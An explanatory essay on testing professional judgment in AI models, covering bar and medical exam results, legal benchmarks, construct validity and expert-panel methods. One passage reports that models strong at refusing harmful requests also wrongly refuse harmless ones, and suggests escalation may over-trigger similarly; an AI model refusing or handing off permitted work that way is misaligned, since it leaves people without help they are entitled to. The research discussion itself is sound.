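# Measuring Professional Judgment in AI Systems

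## What professional judgment is and what an answer key leaves out

Professional judgment is the ability to decide well when rules and knowledge do not determine the answer. Lawyers, doctors, nurses and engineers all need it, and the bodies that license them have long tried to test for it. The same problem now arises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models pass the written exams that admit people to law and medicine, and lawyers already use them to review contracts, summarise cases and draft court papers. Passing an exam shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would notice a problem nobody mentioned, hand over a matter it should not decide, or work out that a client wants something they did not ask for.

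In *A Plea for Judgment*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2011) argued that someone who knows what engineers know but lacks engineering judgment is useful in the way a reference book is, but is not a competent engineer. Judgment in this sense is the disposition to act as competent members of a discipline act. People acquire it by practising under supervision, and Davis knew of no reliable algorithm for it. He also wrote that good judgment takes in all the relevant considerations, including some that nobody knew in advance would be relevant. This is a problem for test-writers, who normally have to list those considerations in advance.

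### The three parts

Davis's sense of the word is wide. For AI systems, three parts of it matter most.

Issue-spotting means noticing, unprompted, the problems that a set of facts raises. A shopkeeper asks a lawyer to check the rent figure in a lease renewal, and the lawyer sees that the option to renew expires on Friday. A patient asks for something stronger than paracetamol for a sore knee; the doctor sees a blood thinner on the medication list and rules out ibuprofen, because the two together can cause serious bleeding.

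Escalation means passing a decision to a person or service better placed to make it, or asking before continuing. A divorce lawyer who finds a foreign pension among the couple's assets sends the client to a tax adviser before drafting the settlement. A family doctor who hears about a sudden, severe headache sends the patient to hospital instead of booking a review for next week.

Weighing unstated goals is probably the hardest of the three to test. An unstated goal is something the client wants, or would refuse to give up, but has not included in the request. For example, a woman asks a lawyer how to sue her brother over their mother's will, but she also wants to keep seeing his children. A man with advanced cancer asks which drug gives the longest survival, but he would give up some weeks of life to be well at his daughter's wedding.

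Lawyers' conduct rules treat all this as part of the job. According to the official comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, a lawyer who knows that a client plans something likely to have substantial adverse legal consequences may have a duty to say so without being asked. A lawyer should also recommend consulting another profession when a competent lawyer would. Purely technical advice can be inadequate, and a client with little legal experience may need to hear that more than law is at stake. But the comments allow a lawyer to take a narrow technical question from an experienced client at face value, and a lawyer ordinarily has no duty to investigate a client's affairs. So a model that added every conceivable risk to every reply would also be showing poor judgment.

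Medicine has no single agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that scholars describe it variously as a thought process, an observable performance and an outcome. They settle for judging what appears in the written response. Their draft scheme gives the lowest mark for completeness to a response that leaves out several critical components, such as a must-not-miss diagnosis or a requirement to escalate. They have not yet tested whether the scheme measures what they hope it does.

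### One question, three correct replies

Suppose the founder of a small software company is about to sign her first large customer. The contract contains an indemnity clause, which commits her company to covering the customer's losses if the customer's data leaks. She asks whether the clause is enforceable, and under the governing law it plainly is.

One lawyer answers yes, gives the legal reason and stops. Another answers yes and adds that the contract defines the indemnifying party as the company and its founder, so a claim larger than the company's bank balance would put her house at risk. A third answers yes and asks what the founder hopes to get from the deal. If she mostly wants a famous name to show investors, a small pilot with no customer data might get her that at far less risk.

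An answer key for this question has a single entry, "enforceable: yes", so all three replies get full marks. More questions of the same kind would not help. Over two hundred of them, an AI system that always stopped at the bare answer and one that always caught the personal exposure would both score 100%, because only the yes-or-no answer earns marks on each question.

An examiner could add "mentions personal exposure" to the key, which starts to turn it into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. This fixes the gap because the examiner already knew about it. The question about the founder's goals is harder to write as a criterion because its value depends on an answer she has not yet given. The bare yes is also not always the worst reply, since it may be all she needs if she has signed a dozen such contracts and already accepted the exposure.

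### The two assumptions behind a key

Scoring with an answer key works when every response is either right or wrong and experts agree on which. Many professional questions meet both conditions. For example, a filing deadline has one correct date, and competent lawyers will agree on it.

Much legal work meets neither condition. Neel Guha writes in *LegalBench2* that its quality is continuous, meaning that responses are better or worse, and contested, meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. Lawyers call the capacity to handle such questions "judgement," Guha notes, and people in AI often call it taste. Guha's benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, therefore ranks responses using several attorneys' preferences between pairs of them. The project's public page, LegalBench V2, gives two everyday examples of correct work that still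 falls short: a contract clause that does not suit the client's tolerance for risk, and an accurate case summary that omits the strategically important detail.

Neither assumption holds in the founder's case. The bare yes contains no error, but for most founders the warning about personal exposure is a better answer. Two good lawyers could disagree about whether the warning is better than the question about her goals. One would say that a threat to her house comes before anything else, and the other that nobody can advise her on the risk without knowing how badly she needs the deal.

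According to Davis, two structural engineers may prefer different designs for a skyscraper without either making a mistake. Equally well-qualified clinicians can also reach different judgments, according to *A matter of judgement* by MDDUS, a British defence organisation for doctors and dentists. But Davis does not treat such judgments as arbitrary. People seldom disagree about the extremes, and even where a conclusion stays open, others can assess the relevance and weight of the reasons behind it. A good deal of professional judgment can therefore be measured, though less precisely than a chess player's skill can be measured by wins and losses.

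### What a score is evidence of

A reference standard is what a scorer compares an answer against, such as a key, a rubric, a panel of experts, or what later happened to a patient. Scores depend on both the standard and the person or system applying it. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a Polish study of the exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The exam committee failed three model-written judgments for cardinal errors and gave them 8 to 37 points. A language model given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100.

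Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different raters, gives the same result. An answer key is extremely reliable, since each of the founder's three replies would earn its one point no matter who marked it or how many times. A test can therefore be highly reliable and still not measure what its makers wanted to measure.

That second failing concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Judgment and mathematical reasoning are both constructs. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out the idea of construct validity in 1955 for tests of people.

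AI benchmarks still rely heavily on answer keys. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which scores answers against a key, and 40.7% relied on nothing else. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' coding also had reliability problems. On 46 papers that two of them coded, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample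 ends in 2024 and may miss benchmarks from companies and specialist journals, where many legal and medical tests appear.

Bean and colleagues discuss one example at length, GSM8K, and judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school maths. They are more cautious about treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning, because solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and some models have probably seen the questions in training. Treating a bar-exam score as a sign of professional judgment requires a similar but larger inference.

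Two checks can show whether a test is measuring the wrong construct. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different qualities. To check both for judgment, a researcher could give thirty models two tests of judgment and two of knowledge, rank the models on each test, and compute how closely each pair of rankings agrees, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. If the judgment tests agree with each other at 0.8 and with the knowledge tests at 0.4, they measure something that the knowledge tests do not. If every pair agrees at 0.8, either the judgment tests are measuring knowledge or the two abilities are closely correlated in these models.

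A correlation of zero between judgment and knowledge would be odd, since nobody can spot a personal guarantee without knowing what one is. For this reason, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends that researchers first state which abilities theory expects to correlate, then compare the scores with those predictions.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out both checks in 1959, also warned that tests can agree because they share a method. If a language model marks both judgment tests while both knowledge tests are multiple-choice, the judgment tests could agree only because they are marked the same way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this problem in AI benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined what made two benchmarks rank the models alike. Marking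 by a language model strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526). Once they accounted for it, a shared concept, such as reasoning or refusal, added nothing to the prediction.

### Whether judgment needs its own tests

People disagree about whether judgment needs its own tests. Some think it does because it is a separate ability. Others think it rises with general capability, so accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, which is far easier to measure, is a good enough proxy.

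Licensing bodies have treated judgment as distinct from knowledge. The *NextGen Bar Exam Content Scope* (2023), from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), puts issue-spotting in a group of skills separate from its outlines of legal concepts, and NCBE also lists client counselling among the exam's seven lawyering skills. The US nursing regulators' council, NCSBN, built a model for measuring clinical judgment in a high-stakes exam, and its research used data from more than 200,000 candidates. These bodies test people, however. A student who has memorised a textbook can still freeze at the bedside, but a language model may not show the same gap between knowledge and judgment.

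The case for the proxy rests on how strongly models' scores on different tests are correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated that a single number per model explained 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. For people taking cognitive tests, the figure is typically 40 to 60%. Part of the correlation arises because newer models tend to do better on every test, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed that trend. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual questions, where treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities barely improved their predictions of which ones a model would get right.

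These strong results make it unwise to assume that a new test of judgment measures anything new, but they are weaker evidence about judgment itself. The larger analysis includes a warning that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying construct, and a set of similar tests will produce one dominant factor whatever else models can or cannot do. Desai and colleagues did not include judgment among the eleven concepts they compared. They also left out any benchmark that needed human marking or more than one turn of conversation, and a test of whether a model asks the founder what she wants would usually need at least one of those.

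There are also signs that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Krakauer's single number explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains only four models, so the drop is suggestive at best. Desai and colleagues have stronger evidence. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to wrongly refuse harmless ones too, and two separate abilities predicted the answers clearly better than one. Escalation could well follow the same pattern, since a model that hands over more of the cases it should may also hand over more of the cases it should not.

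The proxy argument also depends on what the score is for. A hospital choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. A test that correlates well with judgment may show this, though less dependably when both models are near the top and almost equally accurate. If the hospital is instead deciding whether to let one model answer patients unsupervised, it needs to know how often that model misses the violent headache. Someone has to count those misses, because a correlation between rankings doesn't give their rate.

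## Bar exams, medical licensing exams and legal question sets

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day, 12-hour test that many US states use. The maximum score is 400, and each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 to 273.

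### GPT-4's bar exam, part by part

Half the points on the bar exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of GPT-4 an official full-length practice paper of these questions, one question at a time, and averaged the results over repeated runs. GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly, compared with 68% for the average student and 49.2% for the version of ChatGPT available at the time. OpenAI checked whether the test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data and reported that they had not.

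The essay part, worth 120 points, has six half-hour questions, each with about a page of facts followed by three or four subquestions. Katz and colleagues used the July 2022 essays but gave GPT-4 the facts with one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded as a full sentence, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, compared the answers with good ones that state bars had published and agreed on grades. The average was 4.2 out of 6, where 4 generally passes. In its weakest answers, GPT-4 had trouble dividing up the assets of an invalid trust and got a question about federal jurisdiction wrong.

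The performance test is worth 80 points and gives candidates 90 minutes for each of two tasks. In each, they write a document such as a memo, using a file of facts and a small library of legal sources. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to have difficulty because candidates must set aside the real law and rely only on the library. GPT-4 mostly managed this and again averaged 4.2. But the researchers had split these tasks too, cutting the instructions down to one subquestion per prompt, so GPT-4 answered the first task in four separate runs.

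GPT-4 scored 157, 84 and 56 points on the three parts, a total of 297, which would pass in every state that uses the exam. But it may not have done everything a candidate does. A candidate who reads four subquestions together has to work out which facts matter to each one and how much attention each deserves. The researchers did some of that work for the model by splitting the questions.

### The top 10% of whom?

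NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documented source for OpenAI's figure, but the figure matches a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. February is an odd choice because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers.

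Martínez recalculated the percentile against other groups:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for July come from another Illinois chart. Those for first-timers and people who passed are estimates. Martínez took the published average for first-timers, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate. To estimate GPT-4's standing among people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his lower percentile. Whichever percentile is right, GPT-4 passed, since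 its score was 27 points above 270.

The written scores are the least reliable part. Katz and colleagues did not report using the official grading guidelines, had no training as bar graders, and knew at first that they were grading a model. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4's true written score was 9 points lower, it would fall below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so none of these percentiles describes a current system. But for any model, the share of professionals it outscores depends heavily on who is in the comparison group.

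### How examiners grade a bar essay

The essays come closest of any part of the exam to testing issue-spotting. The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)* lists their purposes, and the first two are to test whether a candidate can identify the legal issues that a set of hypothetical facts raises and separate relevant material from irrelevant.

Olson (2019), in *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests*, describes how the written parts of bar exams are graded. Graders receive the drafting committee's analysis of the issues in each question. Before official grading begins, they read at least 30 papers, comparing grades after every five or so and resolving differences. They then sort papers by quality, often on a scale of 1 to 6. Olson advises graders to treat each paper as an empty bucket and look for reasons to add points. A candidate who states the right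 rule and applies it sensibly can earn substantial credit even if the conclusion is wrong.

The Bar Examiner's *It's All Relative* explains that these grades are relative, so a 6 means that a paper is among the best that one grader has seen. Examiners later rescale the written grades to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores. GPT-4's answers were never graded against other examinees' papers in this way, and its 84 and 56 points are simply 70% of the maximum, the same share as 4.2 out of 6.

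Even under official grading, an essay would only partly test issue-spotting, because the candidate knows that there are issues to find and that somebody chose the facts. If an exam question about a house sale mentions that the seller's brother also signed the deed, that detail is probably there for a reason. In a law office, the same signature might be on page 30 of a folder that a client brought in to ask about a boundary fence.

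The questions at the end of the facts narrow the search further. Olson gives the example of a candidate who discusses whether a contract was valid when the question is only how much the plaintiff can recover. Graders can generally ignore that discussion. The Tennessee Board of Law Examiners' *Suggestions for Answering Essay Questions* (2019) advises candidates to answer the question rather than argue with it, and not to pad the answer with issues that the question clearly does not test. This is sensible advice for an exam, but a practicing lawyer who doubted that the contract was valid would need to tell the client before estimating the damages.

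Bar grading also does little to discourage false alarms. For a human candidate, the main drawback of raising irrelevant points is the time it takes, which is scarce in a 30-minute essay. A language model can list twenty possible issues in seconds. A grader looking for reasons to add points will credit the four that matter, but a client would have to work out which four those are. Olson says the less cluttered of two otherwise equal papers is better, but adds that both may get the same grade.

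### What the NextGen exam adds

NCBE has since built the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, which covers client counselling, negotiation and managing client relationships as well as research, writing and issue-spotting. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed its first sitting, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Fifty-two jurisdictions are due to adopt the exam by July 2028.

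Much of the counselling material is in NCBE's integrated question sets, which make up 21% of the score. A counselling set gives candidates a client's story, usually with some legal sources, and about 24 minutes to answer multiple-choice and short-answer questions. NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets* includes one about a tenant whose apartment has flooded. According to the interview notes, she has a limited budget, cannot afford to move out of the complex, relies on a nearby bus to get to work, and wants to renew her yearly lease.

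In one exam question, a client's landlord offers her a settlement. She would move to a dry apartment in the same complex at the same rent and get two months' rent back, but the new lease would run month to month. The candidate must list two drawbacks of the offer, taking into account the client's "known objectives, interests, and constraints". Accepted answers include losing the protection of a one-year lease, paying to move, and getting nothing back for the fans and vacuum she rented to dry the carpet. Each correct answer earns one point.

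This question tests whether a candidate can connect a legal term to a particular person's life. A month-to-month lease might suit a student leaving in the summer, but it is a problem for this tenant. GPT-4 scored 297 on the older exam, which had no counselling sets, so that result cannot be used as a score on this one.

The word "known" in the question matters because the tenant has already said what she wants, and the notes state it in a few lines. The candidate is asked for two more drawbacks to the offer, and so knows that at least two exist. The candidate doesn't have to work out whether there is a problem, or ask the tenant whether she would rather leave the building if she could afford it. A system could get full marks here and still fail to discover a goal that a client hadn't mentioned.

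The longer performance tasks, worth 30% of the score, require even less issue-spotting. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2025) says that each writing assignment names the issues to address. Candidates lose credit if they miss a named issue and get no extra credit for raising others. Before the exam's launch, Arrington (2025) argued more broadly that early sample questions still mostly tested legal doctrine and that the integrated sets were only slightly better.

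The new grading method, however, would suit AI systems better, because a researcher could apply the same scoring guides to a model's answers without first collecting human papers to rank them against. Two people independently score each written answer against fixed criteria, and a team leader or group of graders resolves any large difference between their scores.

### Legal question sets built for models

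Researchers have also written legal tests specifically for AI. For *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources and tested 20 models on them. Lawyers and law professors wrote many of the tasks, which fall into six kinds of reasoning: spotting issues, recalling a rule, applying it, reaching a conclusion under it, interpreting legal language, and understanding legal arguments. The first four follow a sequence that American law schools teach for analysing a case.

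Most items are short. In one recall task, the model must state the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court. In a conclusion task, the model is given the rule that one body of law covers sales of goods and another covers services and land, and must say which governs the sale of a bicycle. For rule application, the model has to explain its reasoning, and graders check whether the explanation is free of errors and contains any analysis.

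In one of the issue-spotting tasks, the model reads a post from a public legal-aid forum and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the post discusses public benefits. The correct answer is yes for the published example, in which someone on social support asks why the agency has demanded twelve months of bank records.

A legal-aid charity could use this ability to send posts to the right volunteer. But the question names the issue, so the model only has to say whether the post raises it. A lawyer reading the same post might suspect that the agency is reviewing the person's eligibility, ask whether the letter sets a deadline, and warn against ignoring it. The yes-or-no format gives no credit for any of this. LegalBench also includes only questions with objectively correct answers, which leaves out those on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Guha's later *LegalBench2* is an attempt to cover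 such questions.

LEXam, which a team of mostly Swiss-based researchers released in 2025, is closer to a bar essay. It contains 4,886 questions in English and German from 340 law-school exams. Of the questions, 2,045 are multiple-choice and 2,841 need a written answer. The written questions come with guidance on the expected approach, such as spotting the issue or applying a rule, and a language model scores each response against a reference answer. The models of the time did worst on written questions that required several connected reasoning steps.

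LEXam's written questions require more than a yes or no, but they share the main limitation of bar essays, because a law professor chose the facts to raise certain issues. Using a model to grade the answers adds another risk, because it can give much higher marks than human examiners, as it did in the Polish procurement exam.

### Changing the questions on medical exams

Models passed medical licensing exams at about the same time as the bar. GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions on three German exams correctly, against an average of 76% for students, according to *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*. These exams describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the best of several options. A model could choose correctly by reasoning about the patient or by recognising symptoms it has seen paired with that answer. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the question.

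For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should reject the other options and choose the new one. All six models scored lower than on the original questions, with drops ranging from about 9 to about 38 percentage points. The largest drop took one model from roughly 80% to 42%.

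The fall suggests that part of the original score, though not necessarily all of it, came from recognising the expected answer. "None of the other answers" is harder to choose because a model has to be confident that every alternative is wrong, and doctors might also lose marks on the altered questions. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, so newer models may well lose even less.

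In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the exam Spain uses to allocate specialist training posts to doctors. Under the exam's own scoring, the best model would have ranked about 1,628th in 2023, with 43 of 45 specialties still open to it.

The researchers then asked the models for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and compared those reasons with physicians' commentaries. The models gave an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option in 13 to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model. For 171 questions that came with a clinical image, the researchers also removed the image or replaced it with one from a different question. Accuracy did not change for either of the two models that could read images.

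An answer key would have missed both problems. A doctor who rejects a drug for the wrong reason still gets the mark, but may prescribe it to a later patient for whom it is dangerous. The figure of 13 to 38% needs some caution, though. Another language model judged the reasons and counted them as wrong even if they were only too vague, which a one-sentence reason can easily be. The four models tested were also small enough to run on a single hospital workstation, so the results may not apply to leading systems.

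### What a high score predicts, and why exams remain useful

If bar scores predicted how good a human lawyer would be, that would be some reason to take a model's score seriously, but the evidence is thin and not very encouraging. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* compared new Nevada lawyers' bar results with ratings of their effectiveness from supervisors, peers and judges, and found little relationship for either the multiple-choice or the essay scores. Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck had earlier found that the law-school admission test also predicted effectiveness in practice only weakly.

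The Nevada result is limited to people who passed the exam, because those who never pass do not become lawyers and so receive no ratings. Knowledge might matter a great deal around the pass mark and very little above it. If so, the exam could be keeping out people who know too little, even though lawyers who scored 320 would receive almost the same ratings, on average, as those who scored 280.

Even a strong correlation between exam scores and professional performance in humans would not necessarily hold for AI. People have limited memories and study for months to pass the bar, so those who pass probably have other useful habits. Martínez points out that GPT-4 learned from so much text that it effectively took a closed-book exam with the book open. Oranje, in *AI and the Bar Exam*, was surprised and disappointed that it did not get a perfect score.

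Exams are still worth running. Software can mark 200 multiple-choice answers almost instantly, and the marking is objective enough for others to check, which is harder to do with essay grades. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of GPT-4's exam 50 times, he got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%.

These tests also give every model, and thousands of people, the same questions. But the comparison is fair only if the instructions are similar. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when Martínez just asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he added worked examples and more detailed instructions. That gap is larger than GPT-4's original lead over the average student.

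Another problem is that a model may have seen old exam papers in training, but exam boards write new ones every year. The most recent exam in the Spanish study dates from January 2026, after the release of all four models, so none of them could have learned its answers in advance.

Judgment depends on knowledge, so a low exam score is more informative than a high one. A law firm could use an exam to reject weak systems in an afternoon, then have its lawyers test only those that pass.

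## How experts are chosen, questioned and combined

A firm that has used an exam to rule out weak systems still needs experts to judge the rest. Experts write rubric criteria, sit on the panels that decide what a good answer is, and choose the better of two draft contracts. Their opinions serve as the answer key, so a model's score depends on who the experts were, how researchers questioned them, and what the researchers did when the experts disagreed.

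### Interviewing experts about hard cases

Experts can often make a good decision without being able to explain it. If you ask an experienced nurse how she recognises a sick baby, she may repeat the list of signs in her textbook. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, an interview about one difficult case that the expert handled. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes its use with experts including fire commanders, paramedics and tank platoon leaders.

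The interviewer asks for a recent incident in which a less experienced person might have failed. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, and the two then build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point. The interviewer looks through the timeline for moments when the expert's view of the situation changed and asks what prompted each change. Wherever the expert could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the other options were and why the expert rejected them. Other useful questions are what a novice would have got wrong and what might have happened if the expert had done nothing.

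One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard fell into the street after its supports burned away. A test writer could now include a billboard in a fire scene and see which commanders mention it.

The method can also show when experts escalate. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 neonatal intensive-care nurses about a bowel disease that kills many of the premature babies who develop it. She asked each nurse to describe a case where they had correctly suspected the disease, then a false alarm and a missed case. Nursing textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early from late ones. In the nurses' more useful scheme, one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly, meant watching the baby more closely. Two or more early signs together with signs of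 infection, such as a change in colour, usually meant notifying a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling a doctor immediately.

A test-writer could turn this into several vignettes that differ by a single sign, and check whether a model escalates at the same point as the nurses. But the interviews only show which signs nurses remember using, and nurses may remember a dramatic case as tidier than it was. Someone would still have to check patient records to see whether the signs predict the disease.

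### Getting answers from a panel

Interviews produce good material for a test, but they don't settle what the right answer is. For that, researchers usually ask a panel.

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed on a question. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as iterative, anonymous and structured. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers settle or the planned rounds are complete.

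Anonymity makes it harder for a famous surgeon to sway the group. Experts may still move towards the majority to avoid standing out, and the final figures look the same whether the evidence persuaded them or they gave in to the group.

Researchers can combine Delphi with the critical decision method. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) relied on interviews to build realistic scenarios about recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and on a Delphi panel to agree on what nursing students should learn about it.

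The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method dates from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures on patients who didn't need them. Clinical trials rarely covered enough kinds of patient to answer this. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps. Researchers review the evidence and write a long list of specific patient descriptions. Each panellist rates the procedure for each patient from 1, where the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. Panellists do this first at home, then meet for a day or two to see how the ratings were spread, discuss the differences, and rate each case again individually.

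The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding, and the moderator does not push for consensus. On one heart-surgery panel, for example, the list put patients with negative and inconclusive stress tests in the same category. The panellists realised they thought differently about the two groups and split the category.

After the second round, researchers take the median, or middle, rating. The procedure counts as appropriate for that patient if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. It also counts as uncertain, whatever the median, if the panel disagrees. A nine-person panel disagrees when at least three members give a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three give 7 to 9. The minimum at each end rises to four for panels of 11 to 13 members and five for panels of 14 to 16.

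Suppose nine doctors rate a procedure 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7 and only two ratings are low, so the procedure is labeled appropriate. If the doctor who gave a 5 changes it to a 3, the median is still 7, but the third low rating changes the label to uncertain. The procedure would get the same label if all nine doctors had given it a 5. Because the label doesn't show whether the panel was split or unsure, anyone reusing these ratings to score a model should ask for the individual numbers.

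NOHARM, a safety test for medical advice from language models, uses the same nine-point scale. Fitch and colleagues distinguish appropriate care, which is worth providing, from necessary care, which it would be wrong not to offer, and they add a third round of ratings for necessity. A high rating for appropriateness is therefore not quite enough to show that an omission is an error, since a model that leaves out care that is appropriate but not necessary may have made a reasonable choice.

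Panellists also give their ratings for an average patient who sees an average doctor in an average hospital. This makes the ratings comparable but leaves out what a particular patient cares about, such as being well for a wedding.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Every expert's rating counts equally on these panels. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed an alternative called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

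Experts answer both the questions of interest and "seed" questions, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a median estimate, a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that the expert thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall between the low and high values about 90% of the time.

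Suppose two litigators, Ana and Ben, estimate what percentage of claims settled before trial last year, for ten types of claim. Ana gives wide ranges, such as 30 to 70. Ben is more confident and gives narrow ones, such as 45 to 55. The analyst then counts where the ten true values fell:

| True value | Expected | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low value and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
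| Between the median and the high value | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The distance between an expert's counts and the expected ones is

$$D = 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each row, and *p* is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). *D* is 0.89 for Ana and 15.0 for Ben. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a *D* at least this large by chance, which the analyst looks up in a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Ana scores 0.83 and Ben about 0.002.

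Calibration alone would reward someone who gave a range of 1 to 99 for nearly everything, so the model also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the ranges above are typical and the medians are all 50, Ana's information score is 0.55 and Ben's is 1.76. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Ben's information score is about three times Ana's, but her calibration score is more than 400 times his, so she gets about 99% of the weight. Analysts also set a minimum calibration score, which could easily reduce Ben's weight to zero.

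Small differences in calibration mean much less than large ones. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions. One expert's medians also matched four true values exactly, yet she scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83 because of how the model counts exact hits. They advise against reading much into such gaps, but a weight based on the scores would still give the second expert about twice as much influence. The formula also treats the seed questions as independent, so one mistaken belief that affects several answers can count against an expert several times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

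The evidence that weighting helps is fairly strong. Colson and Cooke found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they tested both on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier tests of this kind because they also used Cooke's scores to judge which method did better.

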